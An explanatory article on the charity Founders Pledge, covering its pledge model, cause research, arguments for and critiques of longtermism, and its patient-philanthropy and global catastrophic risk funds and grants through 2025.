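# Founders Pledge: its writing on longtermism and its changing cause priorities

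## How Founders Pledge works and what it first recommended

Founders Pledge is a charity, launched in London in 2015, whose members are entrepreneurs and investors. Each member signs a binding promise to give away part of what they earn when they sell a company, and the charity's researchers advise them on where the money could do the most good. By January 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Our story*, more than 2,000 people from over 40 countries had joined, pledged more than $10 billion, and donated more than $1 billion. Joining is free. Donors and foundations, including Open Philanthropy (a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving), pay for the staff, and members covered over 40% of operating expenses in 2023.

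Founders Pledge's research began with problems facing people and animals alive today, and with climate change. It published a report on existential risk in 2019, set up pooled funds for the long-term future and catastrophic risks from 2021 onward, and later wrote about AI. How far this amounts to a change of priorities depends partly on whether one means the researchers' priorities or the members', because the researchers only make recommendations and the members decide where to give.

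### From signature to donation

Founders make the pledge before they know what their shares will be worth. It legally binds them to give at least 2% of their personal proceeds to charity when they sell the business. Many pledge more. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, counted 489 pledges in 2016 and put the average at 4%. Founders owe nothing until the sale, which the technology business calls an exit. They then typically pay the money into a donor-advised fund at Founders Pledge, a charitable account that lets donors take the tax relief when they pay in and choose the charities later. Before they choose, staff ask what they care about and recommend charities that fit.

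If a founder owns 40% of a company that sells for $50 million, the founder's personal gain is $20 million. The pledge applies only to that gain, so a 2% pledge comes to $400,000 and a 4% pledge to $800,000. The founder pays the pledged amount into the fund and claims the tax relief. The contract fixes only the amount, so all of it may go to a charity that the researchers recommend, or all of it to the founder's old school.

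Members use that freedom to support many causes. Founders Pledge's *2022 FP Impact Report* lists 616 grants that year, worth $67 million, across 37 cause areas. About 39% of the money ($26 million) went to what the charity classes as high-impact opportunities. The share over ten years is similar. Founders Pledge counts more than $323 million moved to organisations that its research identified as high-impact, out of the roughly $1 billion that members have donated in total. Matt Lerner, the research director, says the organisation both gets successful entrepreneurs to give at all and tries to influence as much of that giving as possible.

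### What its founder expected in 2015

David Goldberg, the co-founder and chief executive, described his hopes in a November 2015 interview with 80,000 Hours, *One of the most exciting new effective altruist organisations*. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice charity in the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Goldberg had come across the movement through a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer, but he took a serious interest only in 2015, after inviting William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, to speak at an event for technology founders.

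At that point Founders Pledge was about eight months old and had 230 pledges worth an estimated $64 million, or roughly $280,000 each, based on what members' shares might eventually sell for. Only five members had sold their companies, and about $1.3 million, or about 2% of the total pledged, was on its way to charities.

Only five members had heard of effective altruism, or of the charities associated with it, before they joined. Goldberg saw this as an opportunity. He told 80,000 Hours that most members either had a cause they "like" or had not thought about which causes to support, and that technology founders were used to looking for the best return on an investment. Founders Pledge invited new members to dinners, talked with them and gave many of them a copy of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. Goldberg expected at least 33% of the $64 million to go to charities aligned with effective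 altruism, compared with under 10% without Founders Pledge. On those figures, the advice would redirect about $15 million.

Goldberg had little evidence for this. Two of the five members who had sold were planning to give to such charities, and he was speaking to a sympathetic audience. But the level he guessed looks about right compared with the later shares of 39% and roughly a third, if we accept "high-impact", a label Founders Pledge applies itself, as a stand-in for "aligned with effective altruism". His other number is much harder to check, because nobody observed what the same people would have given to without the advice. The charity's claim to make a difference depends on that comparison.

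Goldberg also mentioned that some other wealthy supporters were "now exploring x-risk as a viable cause area to support". X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Some of the charity's backers were therefore considering the subject four years before its researchers published a report on it, though "exploring" doesn't imply a commitment to fund it, and Goldberg gave no sums.

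### The first recommendations

The early research reports covered a wide range of subjects. Each focused on one cause, assessed which kinds of work in it were effective, and recommended one or two charities.

Founders Pledge says its climate strategy has favoured innovation in neglected low-carbon technologies since 2018. It argues that clean energy has grown slowly for thirty years while demand in developing countries is rising fast, and that a modest sum spent on advocacy can shift much larger public budgets. Its early recommendations were the Clean Air Task Force, an American policy group, and the Coalition for Rainforest Nations. In its advice for 2025, Founders Pledge still ranked the Task Force as the leading climate advocacy organisation in the United States.

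In November 2018, *Cause Area Report* (Capriati, 2018) covered farmed animals and recommended The Humane League, which presses companies to treat chickens better. Capriati judged the field badly short of money. About 3% of American giving went to animals and the environment together, and about 1% of that went to farmed animals, or 0.03% of the total. The main evidence came from the campaign against battery cages in the United States. By early 2016, more than 200 companies had promised to go cage-free within ten years, which would spare an estimated 225 million hens a year from cages if they kept their promises. Capriati concluded from the timing of the promises and from interviews that campaigners had been instrumental in winning them.

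The report acknowledges several limits. Donors wanted advice quickly, so Capriati skipped the usual survey of a whole field and examined a single type of work that already looked promising. Capriati considered only two charities, and the second could not supply its documents in time. Much of the case relied on analyses by Open Philanthropy, which was the largest funder of such campaigns and, as the report discloses, also a donor to Founders Pledge. The reforms themselves might do harm, because aviaries (the multi-level barns that replace cages) and new chicken breeds could turn out worse for the birds. Capriati put the probability of harm at 5 to 10%. Donors who disliked that risk could wait for a fuller study.

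Founders Pledge next looked at mental health. It says its researchers searched more than a hundred charities and preferred those that worked in poor countries, gathered new evidence, and relied on "task-shifting", which means training people with less schooling than a doctor or psychologist to deliver treatment. In *Mental health*, Halstead, Hoeijmakers and Snowden (2019) chose StrongMinds, which runs group talking therapy for women with depression in Uganda. They estimated that it prevented the equivalent of one year of severe depression for $200 to $299.

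That recommendation drew more criticism than the others. *StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum (the movement's main discussion site), objected that the charity had made little effort to measure its results and had not tracked patients after treatment. Founders Pledge staff partly accepted the criticism. They had rated StrongMinds as five to six times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor households, but lowered this to between one and two times after discounting for the weak evidence. They still thought it a reasonable bet, because they aim for the highest expected benefit and accept less certainty to get it.

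None of these early picks concerned extinction or AI. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* (2018) lists that year's grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, whether or not it could end humanity. But the grant was for general support, and a funder's filing category is poor evidence of what the recipient was researching.

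### Three worldviews, and the question between them

Because the causes were so different, the researchers decided which to compare by sorting donors by "worldview", or basic moral focus. They recognised three: people alive now, animals, and the long-term future. The last corresponds to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most, or are at least a key moral priority. Lerner has described a research team of eleven that works across all three, with climate as a separate line of work.

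He explained in a reply to a 13 May 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that a member who supports work on a rare disease may well agree to support work on malaria instead, but that it is much harder to get the same member to care much more about chickens. The staff therefore focused on ranking causes within each worldview and avoided ranking the worldviews themselves.

The charity also does not tailor its advice to preferences much narrower than a worldview. Lerner thinks that helping someone find a better arts charity, or a better school programme in America, would dilute Founders Pledge's purpose: "We try to move money to the best stuff, not to better stuff." This fits a little awkwardly with letting donors choose the worldview, because in practice "best" has to mean best for people or best for animals, and the donor decides which.

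Animal welfare did poorly under this arrangement. In 2023 the charity had no researcher dedicated to it, and its recommendations had historically come from partner organisations. Founders Pledge's *Compassion in World Farming USA*, for example, relied on advice from Farmed Animal Funders, a network of donors, rather than on an independent assessment of the group's impact by staff. The 2018 report was a partial exception, since Capriati investigated The Humane League but took the shortlist from other evaluators. The research director attributed the lack of attention to less money having moved within this worldview than within the others, but he was unsure which had caused which. Perhaps few members cared about animals, so there was little reason to hire, or perhaps members gave little because nobody on the staff was producing recommendations for them. Capriati's remark that many donors had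 asked for advice on farmed animals lends some support to the second explanation, though donors who ask for advice may not go on to give.

The post that prompted his reply argued that the neglected comparison mattered most. By its estimate, campaigns for better treatment of chickens raised for meat did about 1,800 times as much good per dollar as the cheapest way of saving a life among the top charities of GiveWell, a leading evaluator of global health work. The figure depends on a chicken's capacity for suffering and enjoyment relative to a human's. The post put this at about a third, using a source whose plausible range ran from 0.002 to 0.87. Even at the bottom of that range, the campaigns would do about ten times as much good per dollar, if the rest of the estimate holds. Commenters doubted that it did, because the results of quick calculations tend to shrink under further study and the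 success of past campaigns may be a poor guide to what the next dollar would achieve.

Founders Pledge staff had already reached a similar result. Around 2020, Stephen Clare and Aidan Goth built a model that estimated The Humane League to be 852 times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, though the moral weight of chickens was a major uncertainty. In *Should you support animal welfare charities?*, Clare also told members that donating to an animal charity means giving less to other causes. Individual researchers did compare across worldviews, but their comparisons did not determine how the organisation divided its time.

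Differences in how easily donors can be persuaded do not by themselves justify that division. Suppose that advice within a worldview makes a gift ten times as effective and succeeds half the time, while advice across worldviews makes it a thousand times as effective and succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The first approach multiplies the value of the average gift by about 5.5 and the second by about eleven. If the gap between worldviews is only a hundredfold, the second approach multiplies it by about two and is clearly worse. The better approach therefore depends on the size of the gap, which the staff had chosen not to estimate as a team. Pressing members about worldviews might also lose their trust, and the charity could then no longer advise them on anything.

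Coefficient Giving uses worldviews for a different purpose. Its *Worldview diversification* describes a foundation that finds several moral outlooks plausible and splits its budget among them. It has to choose because it allocates large sums across causes, whereas Founders Pledge can leave the choice to each member. Coefficient Giving thinks that smaller donors, or donors with firm convictions, may sensibly stay within one area. *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* criticizes the categories themselves. It points out that pain relief for human fetuses seems to fit better with animal welfare than with global health, and proposes sorting causes by whether they reduce suffering, reliably build up human capacities, or offer a small chance of a very large benefit.

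The research director did not defend the arrangement strongly. He wrote that his team had discussed cross-worldview comparisons "on and off in a fairly unstructured way" and that he was not sure what would come next. He called the post a good nudge to think more seriously about them, and about whether the charity could include effects on animals in its global health calculations even if it kept the worldviews separate.

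## The case for longtermism put to members, 2019 to 2020

Founders Pledge made its case for protecting the long-term future in two texts. John Halstead, one of its researchers, wrote the report *Safeguarding the future* (2019). A shorter article, *The case for longtermism and safeguarding the future*, followed. It is undated, but it cites the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and mentions an investment fund that the charity was still looking into. Founders Pledge announced that fund on 27 October 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Founders Pledge* page, so the article must date from 2020 or the first ten months of 2021.

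The two texts recommend the same five organisations to different readers. Halstead wrote for members who already care about future generations. The later article recommends the organisations to anyone who wants to do as much good as possible, which is a more ambitious claim and needs more argument.

### From natural to human-made risk

In Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary* (2019), Halstead first argues that natural risks are probably small, because humanity has survived 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes. He gives no calculation, but a rough one supports him. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity in each century, the odds of lasting 2,000 centuries would be about two in a billion. The survival record is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to observe it. Still, mammal species typically last around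 a million years, which also points to a natural risk far below 1% a century.

Human-made risks have no comparable record. Halstead traced them to the Industrial Revolution, after which living standards and the capacity to make war rose steeply, and to the invention of nuclear weapons in 1945. The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 64,000 weapons in 1986, and the United States and Russia still had around 4,000 each when he wrote. Smoke from a large nuclear war might block out the sun and disrupt farming for years, though experts disagree about how severe this would be. Scientists had already built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch, and the cost of making genes had fallen by many orders of magnitude. Causing a biological catastrophe still took substantial expertise, but Halstead expected it to require less over time.

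Halstead concludes, from the evidence and surveys of experts, that the overall risk this century is "plausibly greater than 1 in 100". It isn't entirely clear which risk he means, because the summary refers to global catastrophic risk, whereas the argument about millions of future generations depends on extinction or permanent collapse. A footnote credits Ord with an estimate of around 1 in 12, but his published book gives 1 in 6. These estimates are too far apart to treat as measurements, but Halstead's argument doesn't depend on a precise figure, because even a 1% chance of everyone dying would be an enormous risk to leave unaddressed.

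Yet few people were working on it, and Halstead offers several explanations. Future people gain most from the work, but they cannot vote or pay the present generation for protection. No single country gets all the benefits. The dangers are also unprecedented and fairly unlikely, so politicians give them little attention. Finally, most people react to a million deaths much as they do to a hundred million.

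He presents this neglect to entrepreneurs as an opportunity. Venture capitalists can earn outsized returns in large markets with few competitors, and donors can likewise have outsized impact on large problems that few others fund. The comparison holds for diminishing returns, since the first people to work on a problem can pick the easiest useful projects. But a market may also be empty because nobody can make money in it. Investors eventually find out which kind of market they were in, while a donor who helps to prevent a catastrophe will probably never know that they helped.

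The summary has separate sections on four risks: AI, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. Halstead ranks AI and biotechnology as the greatest threats. He puts the chance of more than 6°C of warming at over 1 in 20, but thinks it is unclear how climate change would directly cause a global catastrophe. He refers donors interested in climate change to the charity's separate work on it.

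Halstead argued that humans dominate the planet because they are somewhat more intelligent than chimpanzees, and that by building more intelligent systems, humans would give up this position before anyone knows how to make those systems share human interests. Even the narrow systems of 2019 often did what their designers had specified rather than what the designers wanted. He also worried that a more intelligent system could make one state unassailably powerful. He suggested building up the field of safety researchers, funding technical work, and supporting research on governance. Most surveyed AI researchers expected human-level AI within a hundred years, and Halstead valued technical research partly as insurance in case it came sooner than he expected.

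His advice to make safeguarding civilisation a top priority is for "members who value future generations", which fits the charity's practice of letting donors choose their own worldview. A member who cares mainly about people alive now could accept everything in the report about bombs and viruses without accepting that advice, but might still have good reasons to fund the same work.

### A definition stronger than its premises

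In the later article, Founders Pledge drops the condition and argues that few opportunities seem as important to philanthropists "who seek to do as much good as possible". It defines longtermism, roughly, as the idea that the difference our actions make depends mainly on their effects on the very long-run future. It gives three premises: future people matter morally, there could be a huge number of them, and people today can meaningfully affect their lives.

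The number is up to 10^32 future people, assuming humanity spreads to other stars. Founders Pledge calls this trillions of trillions of times the number alive today, but the ratio is about 10^22, or roughly a hundredth of one trillion trillion. This error doesn't affect the argument. The assumption about space matters more. If 100 million people were born each year on Earth for another 500 million years, the total would be 5 × 10^16, which is still vast but smaller by a factor of about 2 × 10^15.

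All three premises could be true and the definition still false. Future people might matter, there might be a great many of them, and we might be able to help them a little, but we could still do more good for people alive today. The stronger conclusion requires comparing the sizes of the two effects. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020), the Oxford document behind the definition, lists some of what the comparison requires. Future welfare must count as much as present welfare, indirect effects must count, and one needs a suitable view about the value of adding people to the world.

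Founders Pledge supports the first premise of its case for longtermism with the examples of nuclear waste and climate change, which may harm people who will exist anyway. But the most direct way it offers of helping future people is to increase the chance that they exist at all. Someone can care a great deal about not poisoning their descendants and still deny that failing to have descendants harms anyone. Even people who think extra happy lives are good must also expect the future to contain more good than bad if they are to accept the argument, and Greaves and colleagues treat that as an open question.

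Other longtermists often defend a weaker claim. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, MacAskill distinguished longtermism, the view that improving the long term is a key priority, from "strong longtermism", the view that it is the top priority. He thought the strong version more likely true than not but defended the weaker one in his book. Founders Pledge adapted its three premises from 80,000 Hours, whose *Longtermism* concludes only that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most morally important things we can do.

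Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 1%, and a project cuts it to 0.99%, a reduction of 1 in 10,000. The project saves 800,000 lives in expectation if we count only the 8 billion people alive, and 10^28 if we count 10^32 future people.

The argument from the first figure doesn't depend on longtermism. If the best global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, saving 800,000 lives through them would cost about $4 billion. A project that saved as many lives for less would be more cost-effective than those charities, so even a member who cares only about people alive today should want to fund it.

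Longtermism changes which charity a member should choose when the gift's effect on the risk is much smaller. Suppose a $1 million gift reduces the risk by one in a billion. That saves eight present lives in expectation, while the health charities would save about 200, so a member who cares only about people alive now should choose the health charities. Counting 10^32 future lives reverses that choice by an absurd margin. Members therefore needed to know how much a typical gift reduces the risk, but neither text gives an estimate.

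### Whether anyone can affect the far future

The third premise gets the least support. Founders Pledge admits that changing the far future seems extremely difficult, because an effect would have to last for hundreds or thousands of years without being cancelled out. Its example of a lasting effect, the framing of a constitution, shows only that some decisions matter for centuries, far short of hundreds of millions of years. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that mainstream economics and policy research typically treats improving the far future as intractable.

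Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020) models this doubt. Suppose a donor helps humanity avoid extinction. Later events may cancel the effect, because humanity may die out anyway from another cause, or another intelligent species might have taken its place had it died out. If such an event has a constant probability r each year, the chance that the success still matters after t years is about e^(−rt). If r is one in a thousand, only about one success in 22,000 would still matter after 10,000 years. The value of the far future has to grow fast enough, or r has to be low enough, to make up for this decay.

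Tarsney's results support longtermism for someone who simply maximises expected value, largely because a civilisation spreading through space could become so large. On some plausible views about the world, however, this result depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Many people are unwilling to base decisions on such probabilities, and it is hard to call that irrational.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) respond to the worry that the far future is hard to predict by looking for states that tend to persist once the world enters them, the clearest of which is extinction. A donor doesn't need to foresee the politics of the year 5000, because it is enough to shift the odds between extinction, which lasts forever, and survival. This is a good answer for extinction, but survival may not last.

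David Thorstad explores this weakness in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, because humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which does not depend on r. Even removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth only v, the value of one century.

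This is a problem for the argument that reducing risk is overwhelmingly important because the risk is high. A higher risk makes a catastrophe more likely this century, but it also shortens the future we would be saving. In the illustration above, f is a hundredth, so if each century contains 10 billion lives, the project is worth 100 million lives.

| What the project protects | Expected lives |
|---|---|
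| The 8 billion people alive now | 800,000 |
| A future with a 1% extinction risk every century | 100 million |
| 500 million more years on Earth | 5 trillion |
| 10^32 future people | 10^28 |

Future people still outweigh present people in the second row, but by a factor of about 125 rather than 10^22. That advantage could easily disappear if a donor gave some extra weight to present people, or if work on malaria had more certain results.

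Longtermists usually reply that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will become very low if we survive the next century or so. Settling other planets might make a single disaster less likely to kill everyone, and institutions might grow wiser. Thorstad thinks these arguments do not show that risk will fall as steeply, or for as long, as the reply requires. Halstead's report does not support such a fall either, because he attributes the danger to growing technological power, which gives no obvious reason for risk to drop after 2100.

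Another reply is that nobody can be certain risk will stay high, and even a one-in-a-million chance of the 10^32 future leaves 10^26 expected lives. The arithmetic is right, but it brings back Tarsney's problem because the decision now depends on a scenario that the donor considers extremely unlikely. The weaker claim, that the long term is one important priority, therefore survives the objections fairly well. The definition that Founders Pledge adopted requires either an argument that risk will fall sharply or a willingness to bet on tiny probabilities, and the article gives members neither.

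### The five recommendations and Open Philanthropy

Founders Pledge recommended five places to give:

- the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, which does technical and advocacy work on AI safety and trains future researchers;
- the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, which works on biosecurity policy in the United States and abroad;
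- the biosecurity programmes of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation that also works on nuclear risks;
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, a think tank on technology and national security;
- research on forecasting catastrophic risks led by Philip Tetlock, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania.

CHAI (2019) announced on 12 June 2019 that it had been recommended. Most of the five picks work on research and policy, where results are hard to observe. None works specifically on preventing nuclear war, although the report treats it as one of the four main risks.

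For these choices the charity relied on expertise and background research from current and former staff at Open Philanthropy, which it called the world's largest grant-maker on global catastrophic risk. Capriati's 2018 report on farmed animals had also relied on Open Philanthropy. This was a sensible way for a small team to work, but a member who saw both organisations favour CHAI should not have counted this as two independent judgements.

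Open Philanthropy itself writes, in its overview of the field, that it lacks "a strong understanding" of how more funding would reduce these risks. This is a problem for both the argument about present lives and the one about future lives, because both depend on an estimate of how much risk a donation removes.

The reliance also complicates the claim that other funders neglect these organisations. By June 2022 CHAI had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, according to an EA Forum entry on the centre. A field can be badly short of money while its best-known organisations have a generous backer. If Open Philanthropy would have covered CHAI's needs anyway, a member's gift mostly frees Open Philanthropy's money for other uses, and the gift's value depends on what those uses achieve.

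The summary also discloses that Open Philanthropy had made "several unrelated grants" to Founders Pledge. Open Philanthropy lists six in all. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a seventh, *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*.

| Award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,032,947 | General support |
| February 2018 | $5,222,653 | General support |
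| December 2020 | $1,500,000 | General support |
| November 2021 | $1,000,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $2,250,000 | General support |
| November 2023 | $250,000 | Matching campaign for members' donations |
| March 2025 | $4,000,000 | General support |

The total is about $15.3 million, of which roughly $6.3 million came from the two awards made before Halstead's report. "Unrelated" is fair in that no grant paid specifically for the report. But general support pays for salaries and offices, so the money helped make all of the charity's research possible.

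This gave Open Philanthropy an opportunity to influence the recommendations and gave Founders Pledge's staff a reason to stay on good terms with it, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy asked for anything. In explaining the 2018 award, Open Philanthropy mentions growth in pledges and the large share of members' donations going to evidence-minded organisations, and hopes that the staff will spend less time raising money. It states no condition about the long-term future. The two organisations also shared a background in effective altruism, which could have produced much the same list without any pressure. Better evidence would be a case in which Founders Pledge studied one of the funder's favoured groups and either rejected it or wanted to reject it but didn't.

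### How interested members were

Halstead announced the report on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2019, in a post titled *New Founders Pledge report on existential risk*. He said that little in it was new apart from some of the material on climate change, but that it might be useful for framing the subject for people who had not come across the ideas before. He added that the charity was finding "quite a high level of interest in the area among our members".

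He gave no numbers. A commenter asked how this interest compared with members' interest in climate change, but nobody answered in the thread. The comparison would be useful because a founder who is interested in a talk about extinction may still give to a climate charity or a school.

A later event offers a little more evidence. In July 2021 Erik Bergman, a member who had co-founded the marketing company Catena Media, let an audience of founders, investors and other leaders at Founders Forum in London decide how to give away $100,000 of his money. Founders Pledge's *Safeguarding the Future of Humanity* says they heard about four of the five recommendations and each voted for a favourite. CHAI received $43,280, Tetlock's research $22,390, the Georgetown think tank $17,910 and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity work $16,420. Those amounts fit a vote of 29, 15, 12 and 11, so perhaps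 67 people took part. AI safety was the clear favourite among these business people, more than a year before ChatGPT. But they were not giving their own money, and climate and global health were not options.

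## The catastrophic-risk funds and where the money went, 2021 to 2025

Founders Pledge soon set up two funds, open to members and the public, to address these risks. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, announced in October 2021, invests donations and holds them, possibly for centuries, until an exceptional need arises. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) followed a year later and makes grants as opportunities come up.

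### The argument for waiting

The first fund grew out of Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020), which asks whether a member with $1 million should give it away now or put it in index funds and give it away in ten years. The member wants the greatest expected effect on the long-term future. The researchers multiplied three factors:

impact of giving in ten years ÷ impact of giving today = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

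Persistence accounts for the risk that the fund loses the money or that its managers stop caring about the original purpose. The last factor is how much more or less good a dollar will do after researchers have had ten more years to find the best opportunities.

They estimated a 70% chance that waiting does more good, and that on average it does nine times as much, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to almost 40 times.

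Financial returns account for most of the 70%, because shares have typically doubled in value over a decade before inflation. But they fall far short of explaining the ninefold average. If the money doubles and none of it is lost, each dollar must also do about four and a half times as much good as it would today. The estimate of this extra gain came mainly from a survey of experts, many of whom saw a meaningful chance that a decade of learning would make giving more than ten times as effective. The report acknowledges that the experts disagreed and that the survey had important limitations.

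Waiting looked less attractive for members with other worldviews. The average ratio was 4.2 for animals and 2.1 for helping people alive now, where waiting had an even chance of being the better choice. Researchers already know a lot about global health, so they have less left to learn.

The report also gives reasons to donate now. Some gifts, such as those spent persuading other people to give, work like investments and might grow as fast as shares. Other funders might also take the best opportunities first. The researchers concluded only that members should consider making investment part of their giving, which seems about right given the model's wide interval.

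### What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has become

Hoeijmakers (2021), in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, described a fund that would start with $1 million from its first supporters and then aim for $10 million and $100 million. In the comments on the announcement, Founders Pledge explained that $10 million is roughly enough to start investing in private companies, and that a $100 million fund could pay its own costs and would be too much responsibility for the Founders Pledge board. The fund would become a separate charity at $100 million, or after ten years if it held at least $10 million by then.

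The Patient Philanthropy Fund's promotional material relies more on compound interest than the 2020 report did. Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) opens with an invitation to imagine multiplying your giving by 750,000, the result of earning 7% a year above inflation for 200 years. The 2020 report gave a real example of a 200-year investment. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, and in 1990 they received $5 million and $2.3 million. At 7%, each £1,000 would have become about £750 million. Franklin couldn't buy an index fund, so this isn't a fair test of the strategy, but the 750,000 figure does assume that nothing goes wrong for two centuries.

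Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*, a review of 2023, includes a shorter projection. It says the fund earned 9% that year and would grow 69.4 times in 50 years if this "(optimistically)" continued. A return of exactly 9% would give 74.4 times. The published figure implies about 8.85%, which rounds to 9%, so the arithmetic is probably fine.

The projection's assumptions matter more, because it repeats one year's return for 50 years and does not adjust for inflation. At the 7% real return the charity uses elsewhere, the fund's purchasing power would grow about 29-fold. The fund held £1.695 million at the time, so without new donations it would reach about £50 million in today's money, compared with £118 million on the more optimistic projection.

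Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* reports that the fund has about $3.25 million invested. Growing at 7% without new gifts, it would take 17 years to reach $10 million and 51 years to reach $100 million, so it needs donations to reach $100 million within a decade of its launch. In 2024, Founders Pledge had hoped the fund would pass $10 million within a couple of years.

The fund has spent almost nothing, by design. It makes one small grant a year to keep its procedures working, and the four grants from 2022 to 2025 total about $12,000. The latest was $5,393 to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

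By 2024 AI had become the main argument against waiting to spend. Founders Pledge acknowledged that experts expected advanced AI sooner than they had before and that some donors were reconsidering. If the outcome of AI's arrival is determined within the next decade, money spent in 2050 will come too late, and a fund of a few million dollars won't have grown much by the time it is needed. The charity advised these donors to "hedge your bets" by giving to both funds.

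Founders Pledge's *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* had illustrated this advice with invented donors. Alex thinks today's methods may soon produce dangerous AI, and gives 80% to the GCR Fund. Bo thinks powerful AI will work quite differently from today's systems and that current safety research may prove useless, so Bo gives 80% to the patient fund. Carol can't decide between present and future people and splits the money equally between the two funds.

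The article concedes that a donor who thought one fund even 2% better in expectation would do the most expected good by giving everything to it, but argues that nobody can estimate such a difference reliably. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that splitting a small donation does more good. Splitting mainly protects the donor from giving everything to the wrong fund. Founders Pledge staff had put expected benefit ahead of certainty when they defended StrongMinds.

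### Great-power relations as a common cause

Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022) begins with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo. The new fund would cover war between great powers, nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI and other new technologies. It would focus especially on international stability, which the charity believed shaped several of the biggest risks.

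A fight over Taiwan could turn nuclear, governments racing to build AI may neglect safety, and rivals who distrust each other are less likely to share information about an outbreak. If better relations reduce all of these dangers, one grant can help reduce several risks.

Founders Pledge's 2026 description, *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, goes further and calls great-power cooperation "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology". This seems too strong, because a country can stockpile protective equipment and a company can fix a dangerous model without a rival's help. The weaker claim that hostility between great powers makes most of these risks worse is enough to justify the grants if the work is cheap and neglected.

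In backchannel diplomacy, also called Track II or Track 1.5 dialogue, experts and former or current officials of rival states hold unofficial talks on subjects that their governments may not be discussing. This work appears to be neglected. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks involving the United States.

Members gave $160,000 to the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center in Beijing. In October 2023, the center held its first in-person dialogue in nearly four years, where participants prepared recommendations for the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi the following month. The money clearly helped the dialogue take place. It is much harder to know whether either president's staff used the recommendations, and harder still whether war became less likely.

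The fund itself started small. In 2023 it received $534,688 and granted $322,170, while its staff advised outside donors on another $5.51 million. Hannah Yang, who ran communications for the research team, later listed the largest catastrophic-risk grants from members and funds together:

- $3 million in 2023 to start IBBIS, which works on safeguards against the misuse of biotechnology;
- $2.5 million in 2023 for a Carnegie Endowment project on stopping a limited nuclear war from escalating;
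- $1.86 million in 2022 to start the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which studies military technologies.

Together these total nearly four times what the GCR Fund had granted by the end of 2024, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. Anyone who looked only at the fund would badly underestimate what the researchers had influenced.

The researchers also designed projects themselves. In 2024, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, they worked with the US National Academy of Sciences on a twice-yearly forum to coordinate the scattered backchannel dialogues, which led to a $429,000 grant. That December they began developing a project with the Carnegie Endowment on US-Chinese competition over AI, for which the fund and a group of donors provided $300,000. Creating projects makes sense when nobody else is doing the work, but it also means that the researchers sometimes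 judge their own ideas.

### Future generations and people alive today

Founders Pledge announced the Patient Philanthropy Fund as a fund for the long-term future. It pitched the GCR Fund more broadly from the beginning. In the 2022 launch text, it promised both to tackle threats to the long-term future and "to protect every human being alive today". It also referred to "our commitment to longtermism" and called safeguarding the long-term future one of the most important things it could work on.

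By 2026 the programme's description no longer mentioned that philosophical commitment, but it still covered both future people and people alive today. It said that the programme deals with "far-future threats" and also acts now to "help protect every human being alive today". The more modest "help protect" had replaced "protect".

christian.r's *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022), the launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the fund as offering opportunities to "both longtermists and non-longtermists who care about catastrophic risks". The post doesn't explain why Founders Pledge later removed the word "longtermism". The charity may have wanted to reach more donors, or it may simply have shortened the text.

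The argument for appealing to both groups is that one grant can serve both. Better protective equipment, for example, would help in both ordinary and engineered pandemics. Founders Pledge thought the benefits to people living now would be enough to justify some grants, which is plausible for the reasons given in the discussion of longtermism. The argument is much weaker for the patient fund, because a donation held in shares until 2080 will do little for most people alive today.

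### The 2025 grants

The GCR Fund made ten grants in 2025, which Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists.

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | How to end a nuclear war once it has started |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | Talks between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear weapons |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI governance with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
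| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on advanced AI, and on AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Government expertise in AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning US–China talks on highly advanced AI |
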